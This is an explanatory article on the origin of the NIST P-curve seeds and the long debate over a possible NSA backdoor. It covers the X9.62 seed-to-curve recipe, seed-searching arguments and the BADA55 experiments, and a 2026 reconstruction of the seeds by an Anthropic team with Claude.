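# What the October 2026 reconstruction of the NIST curve seeds means for suspicions of an NSA backdoor

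## What is a curve seed, and why does it matter who chose it?

The NIST prime curves are five elliptic curves, named P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000. Software uses them to sign data and to agree on encryption keys. Each curve has a distinguishing coefficient, which a public recipe produces from a 160-bit number called the seed. NIST published each seed alongside its coefficient. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, supplied the seeds but did not say how it had picked them. Some cryptographers suspected a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that anyone who knows of it can use. In October 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, showed that the seeds came from an ordinary pseudorandom generator started from a clock reading.

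### Signatures and the discrete logarithm

Public-key cryptography gives each user two linked numbers, a private key that the user keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2000), also known as FIPS 186-2, includes the five curves and covers the use of such pairs for signing. The signer feeds a message and the private key into an algorithm and gets back a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if somebody has altered the message since it was signed. Only the holder of the private key could have made the signature, so the holder cannot plausibly deny having signed the message.

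Of the three signing methods in FIPS 186-2, only the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) uses elliptic curves. ECDSA is the most widely used standard in elliptic curve cryptography, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is a set of points (x, y) that solve an equation. All five NIST prime curves have the same form:

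y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means dividing the result of each calculation by p and keeping only the remainder, so x and y are always whole numbers between 0 and p − 1. NIST chose the −3, and primes of a special form, to make the arithmetic fast. For P-256, p is 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1. Once p is fixed, such curves differ only in the coefficient b.

Points on a curve can be added together. On an ordinary graph, the rule is to draw a line through two points, find where it meets the curve a third time, and reflect that point across the horizontal axis. The formulas for this rule also work modulo p, although there is no picture to draw. An extra point, the "point at infinity", acts as zero. Everyone who uses a given curve shares a fixed, published point G, called the base point. A user picks a secret whole number k as the private key and publishes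 kG, the sum of k copies of G, as the public key.

Computing kG is quick even when k has 256 binary digits. You can double G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then add the ones you need, which takes a few hundred steps in total. Finding k from G and kG is called the discrete logarithm problem, and for a well-chosen curve nobody has published a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer. The best general methods take about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve. For P-256, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, a 39-digit number.

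In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman built a key-exchange system on a similar one-way calculation, using powers of a number modulo a prime instead of points. Bernstein and Lange (2024) recount in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* that a family of attacks called index calculus then weakened that system over decades, forcing its users to adopt larger and larger numbers. Victor Miller in 1986 and Neal Koblitz in 1987 proposed elliptic curves because index calculus did not seem to work on them. That has held up well for suitable curves over prime fields, and Bernstein and Lange write that most cryptographic applications now rely on elliptic curves.

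In ECDSA the signer has a private key d and a public key Q = dG, where G is the curve's base point. To sign a message, the signer reduces it to a number h and picks a fresh secret number k. The signature is the pair (r, s), where r is the x-coordinate of the point kG and s = (h + dr)/k, computed modulo the order of G. The verifier knows neither d nor k, but can compute (h/s)G + (r/s)Q, which equals kG if the signature is genuine, and check that its x-coordinate matches r. Anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem on that curve could recover d from Q and sign anything in the owner's name.

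### What b changes

The number of points on a curve, called its order, depends on b, but nobody can read it off the equation. In a small example with p = 11 and b = 1, the equation has 16 solutions, and the point at infinity makes the order 17, which is prime. Changing b to 3 makes the order 16.

The difference has a large effect on security because general attacks on the discrete logarithm problem can deal with each prime factor of the order separately. On a curve with 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 points, the problem splits into four trivial ones, while on a curve with 17 points it does not split. The same applies to the much larger curves used in practice. A curve's order always lies within about 2√p of p, but whether it is prime, a product of small factors, or something in between varies from one b to the next. All five NIST prime curves have prime order, so every point except the one at infinity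 can serve as a base point. NIST described its own base points as samples that users were free to replace.

A few kinds of curve are weak for subtler reasons. If the order equals p exactly, a known shortcut makes discrete logarithms very easy. Another shortcut moves the problem from the curve back into ordinary modular arithmetic, where index calculus works again. This helps an attacker only when a quantity called the embedding degree is small, and on a typical curve that degree is enormous. Designers can test for both weaknesses, but they can't test for one that only somebody else knows about. Cook (2026) raises this worry in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writing that nearly every b should give a secure curve, as far as anyone knows, but that a person with inside information could in principle engineer a b that gives an insecure one.

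### From seed to curve

The recipe that turns a seed into b comes from ANSI X9.62, a standard for ECDSA that a committee serving the American financial industry drew up in 1998. *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) restates it for NIST's current rules. The recipe uses SHA-1, a hash function that scrambles any input into a 160-bit output that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. The steps, with the figures for P-256 filled in, are as follows.

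1. Choose an arbitrary 160-bit string as the seed. The published one for P-256, in hexadecimal, is c49d3608 86e70493 6a6678e1 139d26b7 819f7e90.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-1 and keep the last 95 bits of the result.
3. Add 1 to the seed, hash again, and keep all 160 bits. Joined end to end, the two pieces make a 255-bit number, c. For P-256 it begins 7efba166.
4. Find a b that satisfies b²c = −27 (mod p). The −27 is simply the cube of the −3 in the curve's equation. For P-256, b begins 5ac635d8.
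5. Count the points on the curve that this b defines.
6. Test the curve. If it fails, go back to step 1 and start again with another seed.

Step 4 allows either b or −b, since both solve the equation. For P-256, only b meets the requirement of prime order, because the curve with −b has an order divisible by 3, 5, 13 and 179.

Step 6 applies the tests described above. NIST wanted a prime order. The 1998 version of X9.62 also ruled out curves whose order equals p and curves with an embedding degree of 20 or less. Chen and colleagues now set the minimum embedding degree at 2¹⁰, which the NIST curves far exceed. The recipe does not produce the base point. Under the 1998 rules, the designer finds one separately by trying random points until one has the right order.

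A designer must try hundreds of seeds or more to find a usable curve, because prime numbers of the required size are thinly spread. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda estimated in 2023 that only one hash in every 192 to 521 yields a usable curve, depending on the curve's size. The 2026 reconstruction showed that the seed for P-256 was the 1842nd candidate in its sequence, according to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026). Off-the-shelf software can now do the necessary point counting in minutes, but in 1997, when most of this work took place, it was close to the limit of what anyone could do.

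### What "verifiably random" guarantees

ASC X9's *Public Key Cryptography For The Financial Services Industry* (1998), a working draft of the standard, describes this procedure under the heading "Selecting an Elliptic Curve Verifiably at Random." Anyone can take the published seed for P-256, hash it twice, assemble c, and confirm that b²c leaves the same remainder as −27. The check takes a moment on any computer and proves that the published b comes from the published seed.

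This blocks the most direct way of cheating. Suppose a designer knows of one particular b with a hidden flaw. To publish it under X9.62, the designer also needs a seed that leads to it, and finding one would mean running SHA-1 backwards. Very likely no such seed exists. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds but about 2²⁵⁵ possible values of c, so no seed produces the great majority of coefficients.

The check doesn't show that the seed was random, because it takes the seed as given. Step 1 allows an arbitrary string. According to Masaryk University's online summary of the standard, *ANSI X9.62*, it gives no guidance on how to choose a seed or how to move to the next one when a curve fails. Honest use of the procedure also involves trying many seeds, so a long run of discarded attempts isn't a sign of wrongdoing, and outsiders never see those attempts anyway.

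Suppose a designer has a secret test for weakness that one curve in a thousand fails. The designer runs the recipe with random seeds, collects curves that pass all the public tests, and applies the secret test to each. After testing about a thousand of them, the designer finds a weak one, publishes it with its seed, and discards the rest. Public verification still succeeds, because b does come from the seed through SHA-1. This is seed searching, which means secretly trying many seeds and publishing one whose curve has a hidden weakness. The hash prevents the designer from choosing b first and then finding a seed that produces it, but it doesn't prevent the designer from trying more seeds. The rarer the weakness, the more seeds the designer needs to try.

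That is why it matters who chose a seed and how. If the seed had been the first digits of π, for example, the designer would have had few alternatives to search through. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, after the magician's gesture. A seed that looks like random noise offers no such reassurance, because one honestly drawn at random looks the same as one chosen after a long secret search.

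### The NIST curves in use

FIPS 186-2 included five seeds of the second kind. The table gives the first eight hexadecimal digits of each seed and the length of the conventional secret key whose strength NIST meant its curve to match.

| Curve | Prime p | Matching key length (bits) | Seed begins | NIST's position since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 2¹⁹² − 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 80 | 3045ae6f | Only for handling data already protected with it |
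| P-224 | 2²²⁴ − 2⁹⁶ + 1 | 112 | bd713447 | Allowed for signatures and key agreement |
| P-256 | 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1 | 128 | c49d3608 | Allowed for signatures and key agreement |
| P-384 | 2³⁸⁴ − 2¹²⁸ − 2⁹⁶ + 2³² − 1 | 192 | a335926a | Allowed for signatures and key agreement |
| P-521 | 2⁵²¹ − 1 | 256 | d09e8800 | Allowed for signatures and key agreement |

P-256 and P-384 matter most in practice. They are the curves behind the ECDSA certificates that, in Valsorda's words, "secure much of the web". A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a website, and browsers check it before showing a page as secure. Anyone who could forge these signatures could pass off a fake site as a bank's. The American government also depends on both curves. The *Suite B Implementer’s Guide to FIPS 186-3 (ECDSA)* (2010) specifies them for products built to Suite B, the set of algorithms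 the NSA then endorsed for protecting government information.

The NSA supplied the seeds for curves that the US government would later use, and did so, as Anthropic puts it, "with no explanation or justification". FIPS 186-2 lists each seed among the curve's other constants but doesn't state where it came from. Steve Weis, a security engineer who later joined the team that solved the puzzle, tried to find out through a freedom-of-information request to NIST. The correspondence is public on MuckRock, a records-request site, under the title *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. In a letter of September 2019, NIST answered that it had no documents on the subject. Weis wrote back to ask whether NIST really had no record of how the curves it recommended had been chosen.

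## Why did the seeds come under suspicion?

People accused the NSA of rigging a signature standard before the NIST curves existed. In the early 1990s NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the NSA had developed and which soon had an elliptic curve version, ECDSA. Supporters of the rival RSA system fought the proposal bitterly. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that these supporters claimed the NSA was promoting DSA because it had put a back door in the algorithm. RSA was patented and earned licensing fees, so some of the accusers had money at stake.

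The subject came up again in the late 1990s, when the NSA offered curves to the committee writing ANSI X9.62. According to Bernstein and Lange, the committee devised its hashing procedure in response. The standard called the procedure "proof" that a curve's parameters "were indeed generated at random", provided that nobody can run SHA-1 backwards. That was an overstatement, since the procedure shows only that b came out of the hash.

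According to Koblitz and Menezes, a banking committee had an innocent reason to need the NSA's help, because counting points on a curve was difficult in 1997. Bernstein and Lange aren't convinced. They cite a 1998 paper reporting that one 300 MHz Pentium II worked through 3,569 curves of about 240 bits in 52 hours and found 16 of prime order. But that paper came out a year after the NSA did most of its work, so it doesn't show that the same speed was available in 1997.

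### Objections from 1999 onwards

NIST announced its curves in mid-1999, some months before it published them in FIPS 186-2. Johnson (1999), in *NIST annouces set of Elliptic Curves*, posted the news to sci.crypt, a Usenet discussion group, and called it an endorsement of elliptic curve cryptography by the US government. Bill Unruh replied that a paranoid reader would take these to be the curves "for which they have found a crack". Johnson thought the seeds offered some protection, because the NSA would struggle to find a weak curve by trying seeds if the weakness affected very few curves, and somebody else would probably discover the weakness if it affected many.

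Michael Scott, who wrote a cryptographic software library called MIRACL, answered the same day that the NSA could have searched for a bad seed, as critics have argued ever since. He supposed that only the agency knew of a flaw affecting one curve in a million, and thought that with its computing power it could perhaps find one even if the flaw affected only one in a billion. As a simple remedy, he suggested taking b from the digits of π and adding 1 until the number of points was prime. He wondered why nobody had done that and asked whether they wanted to be distrusted.

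Another participant, John Savard, guessed that the NSA didn't feel distrusted and so saw no need for such a display. He compared the curves to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1970s government cipher whose tables of constants also came from a search for the best values.

Scott complained that the published procedure couldn't rule out a flaw in the curves, though he didn't claim to know of one. The complaint persisted after the thread ended. In 2005 Brainpool, a German-led working group designing its own curves, listed the unexplained seeds as a "major issue" and derived its own seeds from the digits of π and e. Bernstein and Lange raised the possibility of a billion-curve search again in a talk in May 2013, although most of that talk was about how hard it is to write safe software for the NIST curves.

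### The Snowden disclosures

A month after that talk, newspapers began publishing stories from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. In September 2013 they reported that the NSA had been working to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing standards. Suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, an NSA-designed random number generator whose constants could hide a backdoor, and then spread to other constants that the NSA had supplied without explanation.

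Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer who had read some of the leaked documents, wrote that month, "I no longer trust the constants." He believed that the NSA had manipulated them through its relationships with industry. He didn't describe a weakness, and people took the remark seriously mainly because of what he had read. They associated it with the curves for years, and a reader commenting on Schneier (2023), *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, quoted it and asked him how it had held up.

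On a cryptography mailing list, Ray Dillinger wondered whether Schneier meant the standard curves, and whether anyone could choose a curve that contained a backdoor. Perry (2013) replied in *Bruce Schneier has gotten seriously spooked* by pointing him to the early history of DES. As the same reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, the NSA's unexplained constants in DES turned out to fix a weakness, and outsiders took almost twenty years to work this out. That history can support either side, because the agency had used secret knowledge to strengthen a standard but had also shown that it could be many years ahead of everyone else.

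Two days after Perry's message, *Seed values for NIST curves* (Nemo, 2013) turned the list's attention to the seeds. Nemo had read the relevant appendices of NIST's standard and thought the hashing procedure looked like an attempt at a "nothing up my sleeve" construction. On 11 September, Slashdot's *Are the NIST Standard Elliptic Curves Back-doored?* brought the argument to a much larger technical readership. The submitter complained of "opaque 256 bit numbers, chosen ad-hoc with no justifications provided". The seeds are actually 160 bits long, but the submitter was right that nobody had published a justification for them.

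By October the worry had spread beyond these curves. In *NIST should publish Suite A*, ianG (2013) wrote of a "crisis of confidence" and of doubts about public-key and elliptic curve cryptography in general. Some people were discussing 1,024-bit curves, several times larger than those in use, although a larger curve offers no obvious protection against a dishonest designer. Scott returned to the subject in *Backdoors in NIST elliptic curves* and blamed "the reckless actions of the NSA" for destroying the trust on which standards depend.

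That month Bernstein and Lange also announced SafeCurves, a website that rates curves against a list of security criteria. One criterion is rigidity, which requires designers to explain their choices fully enough to leave themselves little room to steer the result. SafeCurves rated the NIST curves "manipulatable" because their seeds are a large unexplained input. Schneier believed that the NSA had manipulated the constants, but Bernstein and Lange claimed only that it could have done so and that nobody outside could check.

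### The forgotten phrase

In July 2014 Bernstein, Lange and six colleagues posted a paper online about how a dishonest authority, which they called Jerry, could manipulate curve standards. Jerome "Jerry" Solinas, who had supplied the NSA's seeds, emailed Bernstein on 23 July to say that he had enjoyed the paper, under the subject line "Greetings from evil Jerry". Bernstein and Lange published the whole exchange in 2024, citing public interest in the question.

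Bernstein wrote back in September 2014 to ask where the seeds for P-256 and the other curves had come from. Solinas replied that he and his colleagues had made all of them by hashing a humorous message, he thought with SHA-1. He said they couldn't remember the exact message or how they had hashed it, which was a pity because otherwise "we could prove our innocence by disclosing the details".

In June 2015 Bernstein offered computer time for a search and asked for examples of similar messages. Solinas suggested "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule", probably with a counter that gave a fresh hash for each attempt. Bob was Bob Reiter, who had written the code but didn't remember the details either. They hadn't been able to find archives from that time, and Solinas wrote that they "really didn't think it would ever matter".

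The 2026 reconstruction showed that Solinas's account was wrong and that the seeds were not derived from any message. He was describing work from about seventeen years earlier. He died in early 2023, so nobody can ask him how the mistake arose. But until 2026, his account was the best explanation anyone had.

Some evidence supported this story. Each seed is exactly as long as a SHA-1 output, which Steve Weis, the security engineer who had filed the records request with NIST, took as a hint that somebody had made it by hashing. Weis also told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) that the X9.62 standard already contained jokes of this sort. Some of its other seeds spell out the name of Minghua Qu, a cryptographer at Certicom, in ordinary character codes. Weis thought this made a plot less likely, since anyone rigging a few seeds would have been working alongside a colleague who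 was putting his own name in others. One of the hosts, David Adrian, called it "classic misdirection". Another, Thomas Ptacek, said that even a name leaves a designer plenty of choices, such as how to abbreviate it and where in the seed to put it.

Others found the story too convenient. A reader of Schneier's blog refused to believe that an NSA expert had kept no record of how he made the seeds, or that the agency, with all its computers and everything it knew about him, couldn't recover the phrase after 25 years.

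Bernstein and Lange had a different objection, which would apply even if Solinas was telling the truth. The published standards implied that someone had picked the seeds at random, and a joke with a counter attached isn't random. More importantly, they argued, finding the joke would not be evidence of innocence, because there were so many jokes to choose from. An office of 20 people with different names gives 1,330 ways to name two or three of them. The writer can also ask for a raise or a bonus, add "please" or an exclamation mark, write Bob or Robert W. Reiter, Jr., and vary the counter's position and format. The options they list give about 1.5 billion messages, enough to search for a seed with a one-in-a-billion weakness and still be able to explain it as a joke.

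A recovered phrase would have confirmed how Solinas made the seeds and limited any search to plausible phrases, which are far fewer than the possible seeds. But it couldn't have shown that he used the first phrase he thought of.

### Weis's investigation and the bounty

Weis had sent his records request to the NSA as well as to NIST. He told Security Cryptography Whatever that the NSA replied once and then stopped responding, and MuckRock lists the request as awaiting a response. He partly blamed himself for not knowing how to phrase such a request. He also found NIST's lack of documents easier to understand after learning that it had copied some of the curves from X9.62, although others appear only in NIST's standard.

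In 2023, after another online argument about the curves, Weis began emailing people who might know more. He obtained written confirmation that Solinas had given the seeds to the X9.62 committee. He also heard the story of the lost phrase from four people, including two former NSA employees. Several didn't want him to quote them, in one case to avoid embarrassing Solinas. He published the results on his website that autumn.

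In one version that Weis collected and Valsorda reprinted, the phrase was something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and Solinas lost it when his computer was replaced or upgraded. When the controversy began, Solinas reportedly tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. The four accounts agreed well, but all of them may have come from Solinas, so their agreement was no check on his memory. Weis hoped that someone from the committee or the NSA would at least confirm the story under their own name.

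In October 2023, prompted by Weis's article, Valsorda and eleven other contributors offered $12,288 for the inputs that had produced the five seeds, or $36,864 if the winner gave the money to an American charity. Half would go to the first person to find the input for any one seed, and half to the first to find all five. Valsorda wanted to attract password crackers, who routinely recover phrases from their hashes, but entrants could use any method, including brute force, clever guessing, an old backup from a job at NIST, or conversations with NSA employees. He warned them that memory is fallible and that some details of the story might be wrong.

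Valsorda thought the fears of a backdoor were unfounded. He wanted the contest to clear away lingering doubts about curves he considered good, and to fill a gap in cryptographic history. He conceded that an English phrase would be "not a complete guarantee of rigidity", a milder form of Bernstein and Lange's point. Others expected more from a solution. The notes for the Security Cryptography Whatever episode quote a prediction that after a solution, "nobody serious is going to take the seed provenance concerns seriously anymore". Adrian, one of the podcast's hosts, had contributed money to the bounty. Schneier passed on someone else's comment that a solution would be "a pretty devastating blow" to the theory of malicious curves, even for people who knew none of the mathematics.

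Searches for the phrases failed. Bernstein and Lange had already hashed many variations before moving their computers to "more productive projects". A month into the contest, IT Security Locksmith (2023) reported that its usual methods had failed and that it was generating artificial sentences, using AI to help write the code.

The Anthropic team claimed the full bounty on 15 October 2026. Valsorda names ten people on the team, including Weis and Amir Omidi, who had contributed to the prize. The team gave the money to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites. Writing for ISRG in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) attributed the long controversy to human nature, saying that some people grew sceptical without an answer and that such doubt "chips away at trust".

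### How many cryptographers believed it?

Accounts differ on how widely cryptographers suspected the curves. Cook writes that cryptographers suspected the NSA of planting backdoors in them, "not without reason" given Dual_EC_DRBG. Anthropic says most researchers already trusted the curves. In 2023 Valsorda placed the fear "mostly amongst non-practitioners", and Weis told Security Cryptography Whatever that nobody he had talked to thought there was a backdoor. He had found people who seemed really convinced only in internet forum threads. These are impressions rather than survey results, and Weis chose the people he asked.

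Part of the disagreement comes from using "suspicion" for two different beliefs. Few working cryptographers seem to have been convinced that the NSA had rigged the curves, and Schneier is the best-known exception. More specialists, including Scott, the Brainpool group, and Bernstein and Lange, believed that the NSA should have explained its seeds. Weis acknowledged that some of the people he spoke to had views about rigidity but didn't believe in a backdoor. Adrian noted on the podcast that nobody, including those who did believe in one, could say what form a backdoor in the curves would take.

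## What would a rigged seed have required?

Nobody who suspected the NSA could say what the backdoor was, but it is possible to list what seed searching would have needed in order to work. For at least one of the NIST prime curves, all of the following had to be true:

1. In 1997 the NSA knew of a weak class, meaning a set of curves that it could break but that passed every public test.
2. The class was obscure enough that outsiders didn't know of it then and haven't found it since.
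3. The class was common enough that somebody trying one seed after another would eventually land in it.
4. The NSA had enough computing power in 1997 to keep trying until that happened.

The weakness also had to affect only some curves, because an agency that could break every elliptic curve would have had no reason to look for a special seed. Whether elliptic curves are weak in general is a separate question, which official warnings made pressing in December 2026.

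If a weakness is common enough to find by trying seeds, other people might notice it too. Johnson made roughly this point on sci.crypt in 1999, and much of the later argument is an attempt to quantify it.

### Counting the seeds

If one usable curve in 2ᵏ is weak, a designer has to examine about 2ᵏ usable curves, on average, to find a weak one. That requires trying many more than 2ᵏ seeds, because most seeds lead to curves that fail the public tests. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), the revised version of the paper that had prompted Solinas's "evil Jerry" email, reports a count of the points on a million curves over the P-224 prime, of which about one in 270 had prime order. The proportion is similar for 256-bit curves, roughly one in 2⁸.

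The table applies this rule to P-256. Its last column starts from Koblitz and Menezes's estimate that there are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different curves over a 256-bit prime. About 2²⁴⁹ of those have prime order.

| Weak share of usable curves | Usable curves to examine | Seeds to try | Weak curves in existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2¹⁰ | 2¹⁸ | 2²³⁹ |
| One in a million | 2²⁰ | 2²⁸ | 2²²⁹ |
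| One in a billion | 2³⁰ | 2³⁸ | 2²¹⁹ |
| One in a trillion | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁰⁹ |

In 1997, counting the points on each curve was the slow step. In the 1998 experiment that Bernstein and Lange cite, one Pentium II took a little over three hours to find each curve of prime order. At that speed, finding a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million would have taken about 400 machine-years, or five months on a thousand such PCs. A one-in-a-billion weakness would have taken about 400,000 machine-years, and a one-in-a-trillion weakness about 400 million. In 1999 Scott guessed that the NSA might manage one in a billion, which was ambitious but not absurd, since half a million PCs could have done it in ten months.

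Those figures assume that the designer counts points first and then looks for the secret weakness. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the designer can run the faster test first. If the weakness were quick to recognise, the designer could use it to discard nearly every seed and count points on only a few hundred curves, however rare the weakness. The total computing time would then depend on how long it took to recognise the weakness, which nobody can estimate without knowing what the weakness is. The computing power of 1997 therefore sets only a rough limit on plain seed searching.

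### Hiding the search

Bernstein and colleagues also ran searches of this kind. Since they had no real weakness to look for, they used a harmless stand-in, a string of hexadecimal digits that looks like the word "badass". In one experiment they treated a curve as "weak" if its coefficient b began with BADA55EC, which happens by chance for one curve in 2³², or about four billion. They also required both the curve and its twist, a companion curve that matters in some attacks on carelessly written software, to have prime order. About one curve in 2¹⁵ meets that condition.

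Meeting both requirements meant trying roughly 2⁴⁷ seeds. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a suitable curve over the P-256 prime within seven hours. Anyone who checked the curve would have found that its coefficient came from hashing the published seed.

This was an easier task than the NSA's would have been. The researchers had graphics cards that didn't exist in 1997. They also replaced SHA-1 with a newer hash function and used its output directly as b. They made both choices for speed, though they could easily have defended them in public on other grounds. Checking for eight digits at the start of a number also takes almost no computation, while checking for a real weakness may take more.

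Bernstein and colleagues next tested the remedy that Scott and Brainpool had favoured, deriving curves from constants such as π so that a designer would have nothing to choose. They presented a 224-bit curve of this type, BADA55-VPR-224. Its seed combined a counter with the digits of cos(1), a constant no stranger than others already in use. They used SHA3-512, a current standard, as the hash function and increased the counter one at a time until a curve passed the tests. Each step looked natural, yet one of the curve's two coefficients contained the string BADA55, which had about a 1 in 2¹⁷ chance of happening.

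It happened because the researchers had tried about a million procedures and shown the reader one that worked. They could choose from 17 familiar constants or their reciprocals, ten hash functions, nine ways of attaching a counter, six input lengths and two byte orders. They also had eight ways of getting the second coefficient's seed from the first, and about three ways of turning a constant such as cos(1) into a string of bits. Nobody would find any one of these choices suspicious, but together they allow close to a million combinations. The researchers estimated that varying a few more details, such as the choice of prime, would take the total past 2³⁰. They remarked that people who see only one procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others were possible.

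They then asked how many choices other kinds of justification would leave a designer. Cryptographers express this number in bits of freedom, its base-2 logarithm, so 30 bits is about a billion choices.

| How the designer justifies the curve | Choices available | Bits of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from hashing an unexplained 160-bit seed | 2¹⁶⁰ | 160 |
| It comes from hashing a familiar constant | More than 2³⁰ | More than 30 |
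| It has the smallest coefficient that passes the tests | 294,912 | About 18 |
| It is the fastest curve that passes the tests | Fewer than 960 | Under 10 |

Choosing a curve for speed leaves a designer the least room to rig it, because rivals can measure speed. A designer who claims to have the fastest curve has to prove it by publishing software.

The study also found an accidental discrepancy in the Brainpool standard that suggests how little the public checks. When Bernstein and colleagues ran the standard's printed procedure, it did not produce the standard's own curves at any size below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document described a procedure that did. The researchers found no sign that anyone had mentioned the discrepancy in the years between.

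The study shows that a designer can search for a curve and still give a plausible explanation for choosing it. The NSA gave no explanation, so it wouldn't have needed to disguise a search this way. None of this is evidence that a secret weakness exists, since the "weak" curves in these experiments had nothing wrong with them except a conspicuous string of digits.

### Weak classes that outsiders know about

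Some classes of weak curve are publicly known. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* dates the discovery of the first to 1990, when researchers found a shortcut that works on curves with a small embedding degree, such as supersingular curves. The shortcut for curves whose order equals p became public in 1997.

The second discovery came while the committees were writing their standards, and some members wondered what else might be found. According to Koblitz and Menezes, that is why the X9 committee wanted randomly generated curves. Researchers tend to find weaknesses in curves with some special structure, and a curve picked at random probably has no such structure.

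The tests in X9.62 exclude both kinds, and all five NIST prime curves pass them. If the NSA hid a weakness in the curves, it wasn't one that the committee knew about.

Known attacks also give some idea of how common a secret weakness might be. Bernstein and colleagues estimated what share of curves each known attack would break if designers took no precautions. On about one 256-bit curve in eight, the largest prime factor of the order is below 2¹⁰⁰, small enough for an attacker to solve discrete logarithms in about 2⁵⁰ steps. The chance that a random curve has order exactly p is much smaller, roughly one in √p, or about one in 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit prime p. They concluded that the share of curves with a secret weakness could plausibly fall almost anywhere in a wide range, including shares large enough for a seed search to find a weak curve.

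The common weaknesses on their list don't support the case for a rigged seed as much as this suggests. A curve whose order has only small factors fails the prime-order test, so the NSA could not have submitted one without the committee noticing. Other fairly common cases on the list involve a weak twist, which endangers only software that omits certain checks. Among prime-order curves over prime fields, the known classes that are vulnerable to attacks on the discrete logarithm problem itself are all far too rare to find by trying seeds. A weakness that could be found this way would, unlike any of these, have to affect a substantial share of curves that look entirely ordinary.

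### Koblitz and Menezes's objection

In section 3.1 of the same paper, Koblitz and Menezes argue that a weakness of this kind is implausible. They take P-256 as their example and suppose that the NSA could break one prime-order curve in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The agency would then have needed to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find a weak one. But there are 2²⁴⁹ prime-order curves, so the weak class would contain about 2²⁰⁹ of them. The NSA would have had to know of this class in 1997, and academic researchers would have had to keep missing it for decades.

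The argument is stronger if the NSA had less computing power than this example requires. Trying fewer seeds, it would have needed a more common weakness, and everyone else would have had to overlook an even larger class of weak curves.

*Abandoning ECC* (Garret 2015), a mailing-list post, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote that a class of 2²⁰⁹ weak curves "dwarfs every previous known weak curve class" and would put the whole field in doubt. He argued that anyone who believed such a class existed should give up elliptic curves altogether, because replacing the NIST curves with others would not help. Green's comparison is right for curves of prime order, but weak curves whose order has only small factors are far more numerous.

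Another participant in the *Abandoning ECC* thread objected that the curves in real use are not typical. Designers choose them for features such as a prime of a convenient shape, and a secret weakness might depend on one of those features. Curves over other primes could then be safe, which would weaken Green's conclusion, but this wouldn't reduce the number of weak curves the NSA would have needed over the P-256 prime.

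Bernstein and Lange reject the premise that a large class of weak curves is easier to discover. They write that people find weak curves by studying possible attacks, "not by Geiger counters". The known classes partly support this. Curves of order p are a tiny fraction of all curves, yet three separate groups found the attack on them within a short time. Bernstein and Lange add that the specialists best placed to find new attacks mostly work on other subjects, so years without a discovery are weaker evidence than they seem.

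They are right that the number 2²⁰⁹ proves little by itself. But known attacks work against far fewer than one in a trillion ordinary prime-order curves, so a weak class that large would be surprising even if nobody had looked very hard for one. People have also had a long time to look, and in the 2018 version of their paper, Koblitz and Menezes reported that nobody had discovered a new weak class over prime fields since 1997. Research on elliptic curves continued during that time. Bernstein and Lange list faster attacks on some curves over non-prime fields, published in 2002, 2009, 2011 and 2012.

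Koblitz and Menezes also doubt that the NSA would have wanted to rig the curves. In 2005 the agency approved P-256 and P-384 for protecting American secrets, including classified ones. If it had rigged them, it would have been betting that no mathematician in Russia or China would find the flaw for decades. They attribute the curves to the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which was responsible for defence, and say that power within the agency shifted towards its eavesdroppers only after the attacks of September 2001. Almost all the misconduct that Snowden revealed dates from after that shift. People who had read his documents reported nothing to suggest that the NSA was ahead of outsiders at solving discrete logarithms on elliptic curves.

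These are reasonable points about motive, but they are harder to check than the arithmetic. Koblitz and Menezes say that theirs is not an academic paper and that some of its facts come from people who wanted to remain anonymous.

### Bernstein and Lange's reply of 2017

In September 2017 Bernstein and Lange told Koblitz and Menezes that the calculation had a gap, because it assumed that the NSA would try seeds until one produced a curve in the weak class. They described another approach, for an attacker who can also produce weak curves at will, and claimed that it would work with a vastly smaller class. Koblitz and Menezes reported the claim in a remark added to their paper, accepted the criticism, and agreed that they had overstated the technical difficulty.

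Valsorda summarises the reply as a technique that used 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed to target a hypothetical class of 2⁶¹ weak prime-order curves. Strictly, the 2⁶¹ counts orders rather than curves. The NSA would have needed to know how to produce weak curves over the P-256 prime with at least 2⁶¹ different prime orders, out of about 2¹²² possible.

The 70 bits refer to the roughly 2⁷⁰ curves that the NSA would have had to search. Only about half of those would have come from seeds, and the rest would have been weak curves that the NSA produced directly. Valsorda's phrase is therefore slightly loose, by one bit.

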